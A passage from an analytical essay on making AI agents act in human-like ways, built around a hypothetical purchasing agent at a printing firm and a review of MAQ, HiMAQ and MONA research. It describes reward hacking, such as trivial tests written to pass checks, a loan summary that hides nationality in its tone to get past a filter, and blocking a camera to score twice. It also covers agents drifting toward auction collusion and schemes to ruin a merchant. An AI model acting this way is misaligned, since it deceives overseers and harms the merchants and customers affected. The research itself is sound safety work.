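| Keystroke | Gibberish | 125 million | Letters into any fluent message, true or false |
| Message or purchase | Threats, absurd orders | 500,000 messages, 10,000 purchases | Ordinary orders and cancellations into a scheme against one merchant |
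| Subtask | Bizarre ways of negotiating or settling a dispute | 500 | Reasonable deals that gradually make a merchant dependent on the firm |
| Whole year | Slow schemes that clerks don't follow | 5 | One year's plan with the next |

Larger units exclude more schemes but leave fewer examples to learn from. If some kind of conduct never appears in *n* independent examples, the firm can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n*. This limit is 0.03% for 10,000 purchases and 0.6% for 500 subtasks. For five years of purchasing, the exact limit is 45%, so the firm can learn almost nothing from the records about how often a year of human purchasing ruins a merchant.

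### The unit and the horizon

When a rule checks units separately, the allowances multiply. Suppose an agent may be up to ten times as likely as a clerk to produce each unit. A plan for 50 invoices can then be 10⁵⁰ times as likely as it is among clerks if the unit is one invoice, 100,000 times if it is ten invoices, and ten times if it is all 50. This suggests that the requirement must cover the agent's whole horizon, the stretch of time over which it selects actions for their results.

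In the paper merchant's case, for example, an agent that looks only at today's savings has no reason to order stock and cancel it, because the payoff comes months later at the clearance sale. A rule about single purchases already covers such an agent's whole planning horizon.

But the late payments show that a requirement covering the horizon isn't always enough. Each one benefits the agent immediately, so an agent that considers only one invoice at a time will still pay all 50 late, without planning to drain the merchant's cash. The requirement therefore also has to cover the period over which harm builds up, or at least the description of each situation has to include enough history to show the harm building up.

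A short unit doesn't always produce inhuman plans, either. In the driving study, a penalty on single steps kept whole eight-second paths close to human ones. But with a short unit, the designer has no guarantee that the whole plan will be human-like. The designer can match the unit to the horizon by lengthening the unit or shortening the horizon.

### Longer units: Macro Action Quantization

In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (2025), Guo, Chen and colleagues lengthened the unit with Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), which makes an agent choose among short sequences of actions learned from people. They tested it on a simulated hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen between its fingers or moves a ball.

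The method first slides a window, usually nine steps long, along recordings of people controlling the hand. One network, the encoder, turns each sequence of actions and its starting situation into a list of numbers. The program replaces this list with the nearest of the 16 standard lists in a codebook. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the actions from the standard list and the situation. Training adjusts both networks and the codebook until the reconstructions are close to the recorded actions.

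A reinforcement learning agent then picks one of the 16 codebook entries, and the decoder turns it into nine actions that suit the current situation. The agent carries out all nine before choosing again. With *n* possible actions at each step, there would be *n*⁹ possible sequences, but the agent can choose among only 16.

*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiMAQ, which adds a second, finer codebook. The table shows averages over the four tasks for RLPD, a learning method that combines trial and error with recorded demonstrations. A similarity of 1 means the agent's runs are as close to human runs as human runs are to each other, and 0 means they are no closer than a random agent's. Raters watched one human clip and one agent clip and tried to pick the human, so guessing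 would give about 50%.

| Agent | Similarity of situations | Similarity of actions | Success | Raters fooled, 2025 | Raters fooled, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPD alone | 0.10 | 0.34 | 68% | 24% | 25% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 0.56 | 0.78 | 52% | 39% | 37% |
| RLPD with HiMAQ | 0.62 | 0.81 | 61% | not tested | 43% |

Both methods made whole runs look much more human, but the agents succeeded somewhat less often. Part of that drop came from the limit on steps. People needed 451 steps on average to drive in the nail, but the simulation stopped at 200. When Guo and colleagues allowed 450 steps, the MAQ agent's success rate at hammering rose from 56% to 72%.

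The ratings came from 19 people in the first study and 22 in the second. In a separate ranking test, the first group judged the MAQ agent more human-like than its opponent in 71% of its comparisons, close to the 74% for real people, but some of its opponents were very clumsy agents. In the second study, where the competing agents were stronger, real people scored 71%, HiMAQ 54% and MAQ 48%. Luqman and colleagues drew each agent's clips from the best five of its 25 runs, so the ratings overstate how human-like the agents usually are.

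Lengthening the unit increased human-likeness only slightly. With a unit of one step, the MAQ agent already scored 0.46 for similarity of situations, compared with 0.10 for RLPD alone. A unit of nine steps raised this to 0.56, a small change given how much the tasks varied, but it doubled success from 25% to 52%. With HiMAQ, lengthening the unit further to 12 steps reduced success from 61% to 56%.

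Nine steps is also only a small part of a 200-step run. Such a run contains about 22 choices among 16 entries, or roughly 10²⁶ possible plans, and the agent optimises its reward over the whole run. The method doesn't prevent it from chaining human movements into an inhuman run. The agent apparently had little to gain from doing so, because there are only so many rewarding ways to open a door with human movements. There are many more rewarding ways to combine human-like purchases over a year.

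Longer units also leave fewer examples to learn from. Guo and colleagues had 25 recorded runs of each task. They trained on 22 and held out three to measure similarity. The 22 hammering runs contain almost 10,000 overlapping nine-step sequences, but only 22 examples of the whole job. When the researchers trained on a random quarter of the recordings, the agent's success rate at opening the door fell from 93% to 48%. With the lowest-scoring quarter, it fell to 3%.

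### A shorter horizon: MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took the other route. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it,

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

whereas MONA credits it only with

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and *r*ᴬ is the approval of an overseer, who forecasts how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to judge without seeing what happens next.

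At the printing firm, ordinary training would reward the agent for cancelling an order by crediting the cancellation with part of the saving at the merchant's clearance sale. Under MONA, the reward for cancelling depends only on what it saves today and the buyer's opinion of it. A buyer who sees no point in cancelling won't approve, even if she doesn't suspect a scheme.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on a hidden set of good tests.

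In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. A loan officer could have written either summary, so a filter on single messages would have passed both. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

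The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera. The researchers varied the horizon and found that agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. But when the overseer's forecasts were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

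In the published data for this setting, reported by Heath (2026) in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with ideal approval led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of these runs also showed no cheating, but the agent showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases. Its training was hundreds of times shorter than the original, so it may have learned too little to cheat.

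The source of the approval matters. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model finish the job and scored its decision. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy, and nationality influenced the decisions again. An overseer would undo the method in the same way by waiting to see whether the merchant fails and then approving whatever led to cheap paper.

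A single step can also still be harmful under this method, such as code that lists the expected answers instead of computing them. Each late payment is such a step, so the buyer has to notice that they are accumulating and withhold approval. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as no single step can do unacceptable damage.

MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid long schemes. It removes the reward for setting up a scheme, but the agent could still arrive at one in other ways. An agent might cancel orders because prices have fallen, and happen to weaken a merchant that it can later exploit. A language model may also have learned long-term plans before this training, from text that people wrote.

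MONA's main drawback is weaker performance. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly detect and correct.

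Still, MONA can do better than imitation. If approval for an action equals the score a clerk would be expected to earn by taking over after it, the MONA agent picks the action at each step that would be best if a clerk did the rest. It therefore scores at least as well as the clerk from every starting point.

In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the aim as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that people can predict. This is a different standard from human-likeness. A buyer may approve a clever step that no clerk would have thought of, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it.

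### Grouping plans

If the firm can't shorten the horizon, it has to judge whole plans. Any exact plan for a long job is improbable, so the firm must group similar plans and ask how often people follow any plan in the group. Its verdict on a plan then depends on which plans it counts as similar.

Suppose the 50 invoices come from ten merchants, five from each, and the agent pays exactly five late, all to the same merchant. If the firm groups plans by the number of late payments, the agent's plan falls in the most common group, which contains 18% of clerks' runs. But clerks would pay exactly five late, all to the same merchant, in only about one run in 1.1 million.

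A finer grouping isn't always better. Suppose the invoices also arrive over ten weeks, five a week, with each week's five coming from different merchants. Paying all five of one week's invoices late, and no others, is exactly as rare among clerks as doing the same to one merchant's invoices, but it would hardly trouble anyone, since each merchant waits for only one payment. With enough ways of grouping, the firm could make almost any plan look suspicious. To group by merchant rather than by week, somebody has to know that late payments can make a merchant run out of cash.

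Measuring similarity numerically still requires choosing the level at which to measure it. When Guo and colleagues combined MAQ with another learning method, IQL, the agent never drove in the nail, but it scored 0.64 for similarity of situations and 0.92 for similarity of actions. The corresponding HiMAQ agent drove in the nail 87% of the time and scored 0.68 and 0.94. The measure grouped runs by how the hand moved, which barely distinguished complete failure from frequent success. A measure of how a year's emails read could also miss whether the merchant survived.

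### Better predictors leave less room

The verdict also depends on how well the firm can predict people. The 5% filter permitted 10¹⁵ plans because its model assigned every invoice the same 10% probability of late payment. A better model takes into account that clerks pay late when they are away or the office is short of staff. It assigns a 99.1% probability of late payment to one invoice in ten and 0.1% to the rest, so the average is still 10%. The same threshold now permits only one option for each invoice, and so only one plan.

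Plan-level methods have this problem too. If a model assigns 99% probability to a single plan for the year, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 follows that plan at least 90% of the time, however badly it scores. The agent can improve on people only to the extent that the model's predictions of them are uncertain. If the firm installed a better model, the agent would be less able to improve on people, even though no rule had changed.

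The firm could limit the information that the model receives. It could also ask how a clerk's choices would vary under small changes that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the suppliers on her list or what she had just been reading. Considering these variations brings back many plans that the clerk might easily have taken if they had occurred to her. But designers have to decide which changes shouldn't matter, so in effect they are choosing a grouping again. For example, changing the date is harmless when the clerk is choosing between two suppliers, but not when she is deciding whether to pay today.

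### When human success is rare

Requiring human-likeness at the plan level is most difficult for tasks at which people rarely succeed. Suppose the firm wants to halve its paper bill without lowering quality, and one human attempt in a million succeeds. An agent that always succeeds must make successful plans a million times as likely as they are among people. A quantilizer can do this only if *q* is one in a million or less, and it may then make harmful human plans up to a million times as likely too.

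How bad this is depends on whether harm and success are correlated. If clerks ruin a supplier in one attempt in a million, independently of whether they succeed, the agent's risk stays at one in a million. If the only successful plan is the one that ruins the supplier, the agent follows it every time. The limit on harm is the same in both cases, so the firm can't use it to determine which case it faces.

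The firm can't settle this from records either. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of successful plans are harmful, it would need about 300 successes with no harmful ones among them, which would take about 300 million human attempts.

The firm could accept a lower success rate. With *q* = 1/10,000, the agent succeeds in 1% of attempts and ruins a supplier in at most 1%. But over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and the upper limit on the total risk of ruin is back at 100%.

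A reviewer would help more. If she catches 99 in 100 of the harmful plans that clerks produce and passes all the harmless ones, the limit for an agent that always succeeds drops from 100% to about 1%, assuming most successful plans are harmless. However, it is hard to measure how well she catches plans that turn up once in a million attempts.

### Extending human work in steps

People who favour imitation reply to this dilemma that the firm need not reach a rare success in one step. It could train a copy of a clerk, give the clerk several copies as assistants, train a new copy on what the assisted clerk does, and repeat. Or it could divide the job into stages that people complete more often than the whole job.

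Suppose halving the bill takes three stages, and people succeed at each in one attempt in 100. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 at each stage can succeed at all three. If people ruin a supplier in at most one attempt in a million at any stage, the agent does so in at most one attempt in 10,000 at each stage, or three in 10,000 overall. The reply is therefore a strong one, since there was no useful limit on harm when the same job was judged as a single plan.

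The calculation holds only if people act equally safely from every starting point the previous stage might leave. The merchant scheme breaks this condition because its first stage leaves the merchant overstocked and short of cash. In that position, clerks might ruin the merchant one time in 100 through an ordinary decision to withhold another order, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could make that decision every time. The allowances then multiply after all. The firm also has few records of how clerks behave in such a position, because clerks rarely create it.

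Somebody must also be able to recognise a good first stage before seeing the final result. Repeated copying shifts the standard from clerks to assisted clerks, and nobody has years of experience with how assisted clerks behave. Training a system to work as people do may even be harder than training it to do the job.

### Typical plans and safe plans

Even a perfect test of whole plans could pass harmful ones, because it would measure how typical a plan is, and people sometimes follow harmful plans. Suppose one clerk in 200 takes kickbacks by overpaying a friend's firm and sharing the excess. A rule that permits any plan followed by at least one clerk in 1,000 would allow this. Raising the threshold to one in 100 would block the kickbacks, but it would also block a harmless idea that occurs to one clerk in 500, such as sharing deliveries with the print shop next door.

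Price-fixing is another human plan, and the agents in Vending-Bench readily found it. Farquhar and colleagues saw the beginnings of something similar when two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. During ordinary training, the agents explored ways to keep prices low, such as telling each other their limits, hinting that they wouldn't push hard in a round, or signalling a limit through the size of an opening bid. They never settled on a stable arrangement, probably because of problems with the training. People who rig auctions do much the same, so a test for human-likeness gives no particular reason to reject this behaviour.

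Many plans that no person would follow are harmless, such as rechecking ten years of invoices for arithmetic errors every night. In the hammering task, RLPD alone drove in the nail with one heavy blow, while people and the MAQ agent used several lighter ones. Raters found the single blow unlike a person's, but the RLPD agent succeeded every time. Raters also sometimes mistook people for machines, for example, when a person moving the ball overshot the target twice before settling.

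Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about KL penalties. The distance from a starting policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is.

The firm can improve the standard by using only clerks whose work has passed a careful audit, but this worsens the shortage of examples. If the audited clerks account for 50 of the 500 subtasks, a harm that never appears in those 50 could still occur in about 6% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the full set.
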